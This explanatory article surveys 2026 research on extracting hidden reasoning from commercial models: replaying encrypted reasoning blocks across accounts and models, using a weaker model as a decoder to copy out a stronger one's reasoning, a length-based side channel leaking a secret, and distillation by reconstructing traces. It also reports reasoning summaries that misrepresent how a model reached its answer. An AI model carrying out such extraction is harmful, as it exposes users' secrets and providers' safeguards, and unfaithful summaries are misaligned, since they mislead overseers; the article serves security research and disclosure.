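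In May 2026, Matthew Green was setting up an AI agent to use Claude when he got an error message about a signature on the model's reasoning. As he explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he assumed that nobody would protect reasoning against tampering unless tampering could do harm. He spent about twenty hours looking for a weakness, with a coding agent running many of the experiments.

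The encryption held up, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unaltered blocks from other conversations and accounts. OpenAI also accepted one model's blocks in a request to another model, though Green found the Claude models "fussy" about this.

Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning. If every account had its own key, a block from one account should fail the check in another. The tests don't quite prove that there is only one key, because a block can carry a label naming its key, and a provider with several keys could use the label to find the right one. Either way, the provider wasn't checking whether the block belonged to the account that sent it. With a single key, even customers who have asked a provider not to store their data would have their reasoning protected by the same key as everyone else's, and Green thought the providers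 rarely changed it.

A provider can accept a replayed block without the model using its contents. Some models, for example, discard reasoning from earlier turns, so the block may cause no error and have no effect. Green therefore looked for signs that the model had read the reasoning. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. When Green replayed that reasoning block in a new conversation on a different account, the model produced the same number without being asked for it.

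This showed that reasoning could pass from one account to another in readable form, but Green couldn't make it happen on demand. He had models think about secrets they were told not to reveal, then replayed the blocks in another conversation to see whether the model there would reveal them. The models mostly followed the original instruction. Green suspected that the right wording would work and published his results partly so that someone else could look for it.

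Green had more success with a method that didn't involve replay. He put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then asked the model to do a short calculation if one binary digit of the secret was 0 and a long one if it was 1, and to give the same visible reply in both cases. The model obeyed, and the amount of reasoning revealed the digit. An outsider could estimate that amount from the size of the encrypted block, the token count or the time the model took to reply. He tested this on eight digits, with ten trials for each. Better encryption wouldn't stop this kind of leak, because the attacker doesn't need to decrypt anything.

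Green reported both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either finding, but might warn developers in its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that the providers in general saw no security implications, but in Green's account only Anthropic said this.

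Green called Anthropic's decision "fine", and it was defensible on the evidence he had. He had shown that blocks worked in other conversations and accounts, but not that a customer could reliably read them. Still, he urged both companies to stop accepting blocks from elsewhere before anyone found a serious use for them.

### Three kinds of compatibility

Panfilov and colleagues found this use within about two months. They first distinguished three ways a block can work outside its original place. Each has legitimate uses, which helps explain why providers might have allowed it.

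A block is compatible across sessions if it works in a different conversation. The researchers also include blocks replayed in a different order within the same conversation. Developers often need to edit a conversation, for instance when it grows too long for the context window and their software may cut or condense the early turns. The remaining blocks then follow a different history from the one that produced them, so a provider that required an exact match would reject them.

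The same flexibility lets an attacker move genuine reasoning into a conversation it didn't come from. Suppose a model has reasoned that a harmless request is fine to answer. The attacker can't edit that reasoning, but can place it in a conversation about something harmful, where the model may treat it as its own decision to help.

Compatibility across users means a block from one person's account works in another's. A programmer could hand a half-finished task to a colleague, or a researcher could continue a long experiment that someone else had published, without paying to repeat the earlier work. But a stranger can also use a block found in a published log to look for passwords and personal details, or to pass a tampered conversation to someone else.

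Compatibility across models lets one model use another's reasoning. A shopping service might have an expensive model compare the two kettles and a cheaper one arrange the delivery. If the cheaper model receives the earlier reasoning, it doesn't have to work out again why the customer chose steel. This compatibility also lets an attacker choose which model reads the reasoning.

An attacker doesn't always need all three kinds of compatibility. A customer who wants training data can produce and decode the blocks in one account, so they only need compatibility across sessions and models. Someone who finds a stranger's log also needs compatibility across users. A provider that only checked the account number would therefore protect the stranger but do little to stop the customer.

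### Which models could read which blocks

Panfilov and colleagues tested pairs of models from each provider in July 2026. They counted a pair as compatible only if the receiving model responded to the reasoning, which is stricter than checking whether the provider accepted the block.

| Family | Models that produced the blocks | Models that could use them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | All of these models and Fable 5 |
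| Claude | Fable 5 | Fable 5 only |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | The three GPT-5.6 models |
| GPT | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | The model that produced the block and the three GPT-5.6 models |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite | All of these models |

In these results, Claude is far more permissive than Green's experience in May would suggest. Anthropic may have changed its system in between, but the method of testing could also explain the difference. Panfilov and colleagues found that some models used a replayed block only if it was in a particular part of the conversation, so a model could seem to reject blocks that it would have used elsewhere.

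Claude Fable 5 was the exception. It could use reasoning from the other Claude models, but none of them could use its reasoning. A customer who switched a conversation to Fable 5 could therefore keep the earlier reasoning, but would lose what Fable 5 had added when switching back. Anthropic evidently could control which models were able to read a block, perhaps through a separate key for Fable 5 or a check on the model's name. But it didn't use that control to protect Opus 4.8, whose reasoning the much smaller Haiku 4.5 could read.

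OpenAI's models had a similar one-way pattern between generations. The GPT-5.6 models could use GPT-5's reasoning, but GPT-5 couldn't use theirs. This kept the newest reasoning away from older models that might have had weaker safeguards. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, belonged to the same generation as GPT-5.6 Sol and could read Sol's reasoning blocks.

The Gemini models in the table had no such restrictions. Gemini Robotics 1.6 could also use blocks from the older 2.5 series, but 3.1 Flash-Lite couldn't.

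### How the weaker model becomes a decoder

An attacker gives one model's encrypted reasoning block to a second model, called the decoder model, and gets it to write out the contents. In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, a customer asks Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime number that divides 8,139,881. The model tries a series of small primes in its hidden reasoning and eventually finds that the number is 1,627 times 5,003. The customer receives a visible answer that gives only this result, along with the usual encrypted reasoning block.

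In a new conversation, the customer sends that block to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's server checks the authentication tag, which is valid because nobody has changed the block. It then decrypts the reasoning and puts it into Haiku's input, as it would if the customer had switched models for an ordinary reason. The customer gets Haiku to copy the reasoning, including the list of failed primes, into its visible answer.

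The customer never breaks the cipher or learns the key, because the provider decrypts the block. Cryptographers use the term "decryption oracle" for a system that decrypts messages for someone without the key, and Panfilov and colleagues apply it to the weaker model. Strictly speaking, the server decrypts the block and the model outputs its contents. The attack needs both steps, so a provider can stop it by refusing to decrypt the block for the weaker model or by keeping that model from copying out the contents.

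Opus 4.8, the stronger model, receives only a question about prime numbers and no request to reveal its reasoning, so its training to keep that reasoning private doesn't help. The provider could still notice something odd in the requests to Haiku, but it would see only ordinary questions if it monitored Opus alone.

The decoder also doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, because copying an argument is much easier than following and completing it. A small model can transcribe a proof it could never have written, much as a typist can copy a paper in a subject they have never studied.

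A language model could still make mistakes when copying text, since it generates the copy token by token and could skip or alter something. Panfilov and colleagues call their decoders "fuzzy" for this reason, although the length of the recovered text was usually close to the provider's count for the reasoning.

Using a weaker model can succeed where asking the stronger model directly has failed. EchoCoT couldn't recover the reasoning of any GPT model, but Panfilov and colleagues report extracting text of the expected length from several, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison isn't exact because the two studies used different questions and methods. Still, a model's refusal to repeat its reasoning is of limited use if another model will reveal it.

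### Why the weaker models were easier to persuade

Panfilov and colleagues say the attack works because safeguards differ between models in the same family. Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and may add filters that check for suspicious requests or for hidden reasoning in the answer. Their smaller models, built mainly to be fast and cheap, often have weaker protection. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* (2026) similarly reports that smaller models receive less alignment training, which teaches a model to follow its developer's rules.

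This makes commercial sense if each model handles only its own reasoning. A rival would gain little by copying how Haiku 4.5 solves a problem, so Anthropic had less reason to guard Haiku's reasoning closely. But once Haiku could read Opus 4.8's reasoning blocks, Haiku's safeguards had to protect those too.

The researchers looked for the weakest suitable decoder in each model family and chose Haiku 4.5 for Claude, GPT-5.6 Luna for GPT and Gemini Robotics 1.6 for Gemini. Haiku and Luna required very different amounts of work.

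With Haiku 4.5, one fixed request worked on reasoning from all the Claude models in the main test, and the researchers didn't have to adapt it to the question. This made the attack easy to automate, because a program could send the same request with thousands of different blocks.

Extracting reasoning from GPT-5.6 Luna took more effort. The researchers needed different wordings for different blocks, and often had to make several attempts and keep the best result. They also had to work around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation. These obstacles made extraction slower and more expensive, but the researchers still recovered text of about the right length in most cases.

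Less refusal training may not fully explain why Haiku was easier. In a post about the paper by Panfilov and colleagues, Simon Willison notes that the attack used a developer feature that Haiku 4.5 still had but that Anthropic had removed from its later models. Haiku 4.5 was also from an older generation, while Luna was one of OpenAI's newest models. Comparing the two therefore doesn't separate the effects of a model's size, its age, its training and the software around it.

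The provider faces much the same practical problem whichever of these mattered most. An old model can remain on sale for years because customers have built products around it. If it can read blocks from new models, every improvement in the new models' reasoning makes the old one more useful to an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues advise providers to give particular attention to their least capable and oldest models.

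### What decoding would cost

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 reasoning traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. They assume that each request uses 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output, since the decoder has to read the whole trace and then write it out again. The total is therefore:

- 10,000 × 12,000 = 120 million input tokens
- 10,000 × 12,000 = 120 million output tokens

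This costs $720 only if a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $6. Each trace then costs about 7 cents.

The estimate covers only the decoding. An attacker who generates the blocks also has to pay for the stronger model's reasoning, which can easily cost more. For example, 120 million reasoning tokens would cost $6,000 at $50 per million output tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5. This figure is only a rough illustration, because other models couldn't read Fable 5's blocks. An attacker who collects blocks from published logs doesn't have to pay for the reasoning.

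Failed attempts would also raise the cost. If a decoder needed five tries per trace, each at the same price, the total would be $3,600 instead of $720. The $720 estimate is therefore more accurate for Haiku, which needed only one fixed request, than for Luna. An attacker working at scale might also have to replace accounts that the provider had closed.

The researchers' spending suggests that the estimate is realistic. They spent about $30,000 on all their experiments, including decoding 315,320 blocks from public logs, so each block cost less than 10 cents to decode. This is only a rough check, because the blocks may have averaged far fewer than 12,000 tokens. But it shows that a small academic team could afford to decode reasoning in large quantities.

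### What happened after disclosure

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2026 and told the providers about the attack before publishing it in August. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets. This time, all the providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer launch the same attacks afterward. They attribute this to changes the providers made in response.

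Anthropic had changed its position since May. A spokesperson quoted by The Indian Express in August said the company had "begun building short-term mitigations for the replay behaviors". Green had reported largely the same behaviour, but the company now had evidence that customers could use it to read its best models' reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues may not have been the first to use a weaker model this way. After they published, other researchers told them about similar techniques. Nobody outside the providers can say how much reasoning people extracted before the fixes.

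The compatibility table records how models behaved in July 2026 and is no longer a guide to current systems. In *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says it restricts the transfer of reasoning from its advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. On some newer models, it also drops reasoning from an unrelated account.

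## How can anyone tell that recovered text is the real reasoning?

Text recovered from a model may be a copy of the hidden reasoning or a convincing new argument that reaches the same answer. Outsiders can't see the original reasoning of Claude, GPT or Gemini to compare the text with it, so they rely mainly on the number of tokens.

### The length ratio

The main test divides the number of tokens in the recovered text by the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports for the request. If the provider reports 2,000 reasoning tokens and the recovered text has 1,960, the ratio is 0.98.

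A ratio far from 1 is a clear warning. A text of 400 tokens would have a ratio of 0.2, so most of the reasoning would probably be missing. But a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the text is genuine. If the model leaves out a 300-token dead end and adds 260 tokens of its own explanation, the ratio is still 0.98. Small changes may not affect the ratio at all. In the kettle example, a model could copy everything correctly except how long the steel kettle had lasted, writing eight years instead of three.

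Close matches in length on many questions are more convincing than a match on one, especially if the model writing the text never saw the questions. When Panfilov and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 decode reasoning from Opus 4.8, they gave it the encrypted reasoning block without the original question. If Haiku had ignored the block and made something up, its text would have matched the reported length only by luck. Matching lengths are weaker evidence for EchoCoT, in which the model can see the question, because harder questions usually lead to longer solutions whether the model copies its earlier reasoning or solves the problem again.

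### How closely the lengths matched

Panfilov and colleagues tested the ratio on 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, after replaying each model's reasoning into a decoder model. For every model they tested, the recovered length was close to the reported length on most problems. They consider this a good sign of accurate copying but say they can't verify every token.

The researchers' method of counting was sound. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so they sent the recovered text back to the model that had done the reasoning and used the token count the provider reported. Qu and colleagues used a substitute tokenizer. By its count, their texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically had 1,403 tokens, compared with the reported 1,747, and those from Opus 4.6 were also about a fifth shorter than reported. It's unclear how much of this shortfall was missing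 text and how much came from the difference in tokenizers.

Selecting among attempts can also make the ratios look better. If Panfilov and colleagues used length to choose the best of their attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna, the final ratios would be closer to 1 than those from a typical attempt.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* gives more precise figures from a similar replay attack. The researchers recovered reasoning on a training set of roughly 8,000 maths questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they counted a text as a match if its length was within 1% or three tokens of the reported count, whichever was larger. For GPT-5 mini, they allowed a difference of one 64-token step, because OpenAI rounded the reported counts to multiples of 64. The lengths matched for 99.9% of traces from each model, and for 99.4% when Sonnet used its maximum reasoning effort.

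The Sonnet traces were short, with a median of 175 tokens, or 430 at maximum effort. Short texts are easier to copy, so the match rates may not apply to traces of 20,000 tokens. The researchers also used the length match to decide which texts to accept, and they don't report how many attempts each text took.

Rounding makes the GPT-5 mini result harder to interpret. Panfilov and colleagues assume that reported token counts are exact because customers are charged by them, but a trace of 100 tokens could be reported as 128. A perfect copy would then have a ratio of 0.78. With traces that short, a tolerance of 64 tokens would also accept texts with large omissions. Rounding matters much less for a trace of several thousand tokens.

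### When the original is available

The EchoCoT study, which used tool results to make models repeat their reasoning, can be used to estimate how often a length match is misleading. Qu and colleagues tested three open-source models, so they could compare each recovered text with the real trace. They asked each model 660 questions across four datasets and sorted the failures by cause. One cause was rewriting, where the text was about the right length but didn't reproduce the trace closely enough.

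The table shows how many texts within 10% of the original length also met the study's 90% standard for matching wording, calculated from the failure counts.

| Model | Right length, copied | Right length, rewritten | Share rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 454 | 16 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 179 | 51 | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 291 | 27 | 8% |

Texts of the right length were therefore usually close copies, but more than a fifth of those from Qwen3.5-Plus were not. A text that reproduced 85% of the trace would count as rewritten, so the rewritten texts weren't necessarily invented.

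These figures can't be assumed to hold for Claude or Gemini, because the share varied so much among just three models. They also don't measure the accuracy of replay, where a second model transcribes reasoning it didn't produce and may make different kinds of mistakes from a model asked to repeat its own.

Choosing the version with the smaller average length error can even favour less accurate text. Qu and colleagues improved one version of the planted text using length alone and another using both length and summaries. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the length-only version produced texts whose lengths were off by 30% on average, compared with 52% for the other version, but it recovered only 67% of the original wording, compared with 82%. A few very long texts may have inflated the 52% average.

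### Agreement with the summary

Another check is to compare the recovered text with the provider's reasoning summary. Qu and colleagues tested this on the open-source models, using summaries written by another model. Across 1,024 examples, they found a correlation of 0.53 between how many of the summary's words appeared in the recovered text and how closely that text matched the real trace. Agreement with the summary was therefore a useful but unreliable guide, though it was more reliable when the recovered text was about the right length.

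On the commercial models, the recovered texts contained 83% of the summary's words for Sonnet 4.6 and 84% for Opus 4.6, but only 44% to 61% for the three Gemini models. These averages cover only texts whose lengths were within 30% of the reported count. EchoCoT may have copied Claude's reasoning more accurately, but the difference could also come from the summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* describes Claude's summaries as the most concise of the three providers' and Gemini's as full of personal expressions, which might not appear in the reasoning itself.

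One example from Sonnet 4.6 is better evidence than these averages. On a question about a programming contest that awards T-shirts, the opening lines of the recovered text matched the summary almost word for word. Sonnet never receives its own summary, so the simplest explanation is that the lines in both texts came from the hidden trace. However, this supports only the opening of one recovered text.

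### Details the model couldn't have guessed

Specific details can be stronger evidence than length if the decoder had no other way to get them. Green's test used a nine-digit social security number, which a model would be extremely unlikely to guess. Similarly, if a decoder receives only an encrypted block and writes out the exact measurements from a geometry problem, it must have read something in the block.

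Panfilov and colleagues also recovered private information from conversation logs that other people had published. Of 704 items from real users' sessions, such as names and passwords, 64 didn't appear anywhere in the visible conversation. The researchers suggest that the model may have taken these from its memory of the user, or that the user may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing it. They cite recovering information that was missing from the input as evidence that their method works.

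The other 640 items may be better evidence. If the decoder was given only the block and produced a password that also appeared in the visible conversation, the researchers could confirm that the password was correct. They couldn't confirm the 64 missing items this way, and a language model can easily invent a plausible name or email address. Logging in with a stranger's password to test it would have been unethical, and the researchers deleted the secrets after classifying and counting them.

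A correct password is also weak evidence that the rest of the trace is accurate. The decoder could copy the password perfectly and still skip a paragraph or reorder an argument.

Showing that recovered text is useful for training another model also doesn't help establish that it is the real reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that, after further training, reasoning reconstructed from summaries worked about as well as the recovered traces.

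### What recovered traces suggested about summaries

Panfilov and colleagues report finding many summaries that misrepresented the reasoning. Their main example is a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The task is to find the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners of a pentagon.

The summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning describes an orderly solution in which the model calculates the lengths of two diagonals, notices that two triangles have right angles, and begins to set up coordinates. In the recovered trace, the model first identifies the question as a known AIME problem and gives the correct answer, 60, before doing any calculations. It then works out the same diagonals but keeps trying to remember the answer, and at one point attributes the problem to a 2019 competition.

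Another Opus 4.8 trace in the paper, on an easier geometry problem, begins much the same way. It gives the correct answer, 468, and then says "Let me verify."

The model had probably seen these problems or their answers during training. If so, the summary could mislead someone using it to judge whether Opus could solve an unfamiliar problem, because it makes the answer look like the result of the calculation. Panfilov and colleagues call the pentagon example a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning an argument made up to justify a conclusion already reached. That may be too strong, because the model's recall seems uncertain and it may have needed the calculation to settle on an answer.

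This interpretation also depends on about a dozen tokens at the start of the trace. If the decoder had recognised the famous problem and added the answer itself, the length ratio would barely have changed. This seems unlikely, but it could explain both examples, since the same decoder may have produced both texts. Two different models could decode the same block as a check. If both outputs began with the same remark, the remark would be much harder to dismiss as a copying error.

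### Reasoning that is hard to read

Some traces from GPT models were hard to follow even after decoding. In one test, Panfilov and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose an obscure chemistry topic, reason about it privately, and reply only with the word "Ready". The recovered trace is written in fragments, with many articles and verbs missing. It repeats words, jumps between ideas, and ends with "This fulfills. Visible only Ready."

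The recovered text was about as long as the reported reasoning. It should have been shorter if the odd style came from the decoder dropping words from ordinary sentences. The researchers also note that Schoen and colleagues found similar oddities in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably did write in this style, but the topic of its reasoning can't be checked against the visible conversation because the model never revealed it there.

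A fluent summary of hard-to-read reasoning can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. It can give the impression that the model reasoned clearly, when a person reading the full trace might struggle to work out why the model reached its conclusion.

### From examples to general claims

One genuine example is enough to show that a summary can leave out something important, but not how often this happens. Panfilov and colleagues describe the number of unfaithful summaries as "considerable", but call the finding incidental and don't give a rate. People who read thousands of traces are also likely to remember and publish the strange ones.

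The EchoCoT results suggest that summaries leaving things out may be a bigger problem than summaries making things up, because the recovered texts supported most of the claims in the providers' summaries. A recovered text could support every claim in a summary of the pentagon solution even if the summary didn't mention that the answer came first. But this reasoning risks being circular. If researchers treat agreement with the summary as evidence that the recovered text is genuine, they can't simply assume the summary is at fault when the two disagree, because the recovered text could be wrong.

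Comparisons between providers need similar caution. Panfilov and colleagues say that hard-to-read reasoning appeared more common in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. But they used a different decoder for each provider, and a decoder that tidied the text while copying it would make the original reasoning seem clearer than it was. To measure a real difference, researchers would need to first test how faithfully each decoder copies known text, then compare traces chosen at random.

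## What is recovered reasoning worth to a competitor?

Even an imperfect copy of a model's hidden reasoning can help a competitor train its own model. Suppose a company wants to use Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its model to factor large numbers. Opus's visible answer to the earlier question gives only the result, that 8,139,881 is 1,627 times 5,003, while the hidden trace shows Opus trying one small prime after another until it finds a factor.

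In ordinary distillation, the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. If that text contains only the answer, the student has to go straight from the question to 5,003, and it may learn little beyond that number. A trace breaks the problem into many short divisions, each much easier to predict. The student learns to write out such steps itself, which gives it intermediate results to build on when it sees a new number. A trace also shows how the teacher noticed a mistake or gave up on an approach, which a polished answer usually leaves out.

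Researchers can test how much reasoning traces are worth by using a teacher model whose traces anyone can read. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) collected DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers for 10,000 questions, mostly in maths, science and programming. They trained two small models on the traces and answers together, and on the answers alone. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 43.7% when trained with the traces and 21.6% without them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.8% with the traces and 17.2% without them.

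These comparisons overstate the benefit of the traces, because training on answers alone can make a student worse. Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench before any of this training, so the traces raised its score by about 15 points, not 22. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the traces raised Qwen's score only from 71.2% to 72.2%, while training on answers alone lowered it to 61.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for MATH500. Llama started lower, and the traces raised its score from 42.1% to 59.6%. On a programming test, the traces helped Qwen a little and made Llama worse. Training on traces usually helped more than training on answers alone, but how much more depended on the student and the subject.

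### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Providers that hide the trace still show the answer, and often a summary. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a competitor could use these to write a substitute for the trace. Their method, Trace Inversion, doesn't decrypt anything or ask the target model for its reasoning. It works as follows:

1. The attacker puts 10,000 public questions to a reasoning model whose traces are open, called the surrogate, and saves its traces and answers. Another model condenses each trace into a summary in the target's style.
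2. The attacker trains an inversion model to work backwards from the question, answer and summary to the trace.
3. The attacker puts 10,000 different questions to the target and passes its answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a trace for each one.
4. The attacker trains the student on these reconstructed traces, each followed by the target's answer.

Step 2 trains the inversion model to give a high probability to the surrogate's real trace t, given the question x, the answer y and the summary b. It does this by minimising the average of −log p(t | x, y, b). In step 3 the attacker has no real trace, so the inversion model generates the kind of reasoning that typically preceded similar answers in its training data.

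The researchers first used R1 as the target so that they could compare the reconstructed traces with the originals. The surrogate was a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reconstructed traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the originals. The reconstructions scored 53 out of 100 for shared tokens, but only 25 on a measure that also counts their order. They are new arguments about the same problems, not copies. The surrogate had learned to reason from R1's outputs, which probably made the resemblance closer than it would be with an unrelated target.

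They then attacked GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model with hidden reasoning. The table shows Qwen's scores after each kind of training.

| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructed traces, with R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% |
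| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructed traces, with weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% |

Training on reconstructed traces raised Qwen's MATH500 score by only 4.8 points, from 71.2% to 76.0%. The gap over training on answers alone is larger because that training lowered the score to 68.4%. R1's own traces, which a competitor can get without querying GPT-5.4 mini, raised it to 72.2%. The difference between the two kinds of traces is 19 problems out of 500, which could be chance, and on JEEBench there was no difference. Llama did better with R1's own traces than with the reconstructed ones on both tests. This makes sense because R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini, so the attacker had little to gain from the commercial model.

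The results with the weak surrogate are better evidence that the attack took something of value. The surrogate's own traces made Qwen worse on both tests. But when the researchers used those traces only to train the inversion model, the traces that model recovered from GPT-5.4 mini's output improved Qwen on both. The improvement must have come at least partly from GPT-5.4 mini.

It may have supplied good worked solutions more than hidden reasoning. In the paper's example, a question about vectors, the visible answer already shows every line of the algebra, and the reconstructed trace adds a chattier explanation and some double-checking. Hiding the trace protects little when the answer contains the whole method, but it should protect more when a short answer took a long search to find, as with the prime factors.

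The very low scores after training on answers and summaries probably reflect a fault in the training or the format of the student's replies. Qwen scored 63.0% on MATH500 after training on R1's answers and summaries, so training on summaries doesn't generally ruin a student's performance. Summaries weren't essential to Trace Inversion. Without them, Qwen scored 71.8% on MATH500 and 41.6% on JEEBench with R1 as the surrogate. A provider that withheld its summaries would therefore have removed the gain on MATH500 but left most of the gain on JEEBench.

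Asking GPT-5.4 mini the 10,000 questions cost only $173.28, though the attacker also needs hardware to train the inversion model and the student. In a separate set of runs, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose with the number of questions, from 67.0% with 5,000 to 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. The paper also reports 76.0% for 10,000 questions, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

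But more reasoning doesn't always help the student model. When the researchers removed the reconstructed reasoning from the programming examples Llama was trained on and left only the answers, Llama's score on a test of short programs rose from 20.7% to 51.2%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding reasoning may not protect it from theft. Their results show that a competitor can get useful training material from a model without seeing its traces. It is unknown whether GPT-5.4 mini's real traces would be more useful, because nobody could train a student on them for comparison. That comparison was possible with R1 as the target. Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench when trained on traces reconstructed using the weak surrogate and 43.7% when trained on the real ones, while its scores on MATH500 were almost equal. The students also remained far behind the commercial model, which scored 85.1% on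 JEEBench.

### OpenAI's test with exact traces

OpenAI can train a student model on its own models' hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't legitimately do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of how much the exact reasoning traces add to what customers already see. The teacher model worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained model, one on the visible material (final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions) and the other with access to the exact traces.

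OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says the teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra. The two tests were ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses, and SEC-bench Pro. The table gives the news report's scores for the largest computing budget, about 520,000 tokens.

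| Test | Stage | Visible material | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The exact traces gave the student an advantage in every row. Reinforcement learning widened that advantage from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench but narrowed it from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro. It also raised scores more than the traces did. On both tests, the student that had seen only visible material scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student with the exact traces had scored before it. A competitor that can afford reinforcement learning could therefore overtake one that only trains on stolen traces.

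The result reversed when the students could use only about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the one trained on visible material scored 18.0% on ExploitBench at that budget, and the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. News reports differ slightly on the budget at which exact traces took the lead. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that they led only at the largest budget tested, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* refers more loosely to "higher inference budgets".

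A likely explanation is that a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens before it finishes. If so, the traces would be worth little to a company that wants a cheap, fast chatbot, but more to someone looking for a weakness in valuable software, who might pay for half a million tokens.

OpenAI concludes that protecting its reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results at the largest budget support this, but they come from one student model and from a company with a commercial interest in secrecy. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI plans to repeat the test with other student models and training methods.

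The visible material was also a fairly weak baseline, because a competitor could use something like Trace Inversion to expand the summaries into longer reasoning. After further training, such reconstructions worked about as well as recovered traces in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, though that study used maths questions. OpenAI's figures may therefore overstate how much a determined competitor loses without the traces.

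A trace has uses besides training. Panfilov and colleagues found that hidden reasoning can contain harmful material that the model left out of its answer.

### What traces can't supply

A competitor still needs a capable model and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. The article says distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run.

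Zhu Wenjia, who works on training language models at the Chinese company ByteDance, said in a December 2026 speech that distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within months. In the speech, published in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏*, Zhu said a few trillion tokens of good distilled data would quickly improve a model. But ByteDance had decided against distillation because the improvement would hide whether its own earlier training had been any good, so its researchers would learn less.

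Zhu also expects models' reasoning to become stranger and harder to read, with more of it happening in internal values instead of text, which would make traces less valuable. The fragmentary reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered from GPT-5 already shows some sign of this. ByteDance has an obvious interest in presenting itself as a company that doesn't copy, but the argument about feedback is good whatever its motives.

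### The reported campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures cover distillation in general. An exchange can provide training material without revealing any hidden reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of reasoning extraction.

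OpenAI's first detailed report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, appeared on September 30 and was specifically about hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune, the activity began at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. It later linked similar prompts to a group of more than 15,000 users, and says it had completely disrupted the campaign by July 28. One of the operators' methods was replay.

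OpenAI described the 16,000 requests as "not necessarily successful" and didn't give a success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Some probably worked, since OpenAI confirmed that related attacks reported by independent researchers were real, and Panfilov and colleagues were recovering GPT reasoning that same month. But outsiders can't tell whether the operators obtained a dozen traces or many thousands.

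If every request on those two days had returned a trace of 12,000 tokens, the total would have been 192 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions that Zhu mentioned. That would have been plenty for an experiment on the scale of Trace Inversion, which used 10,000 questions, and it might have helped with a few specific skills, but it wouldn't have been enough to explain a frontier model's overall abilities.

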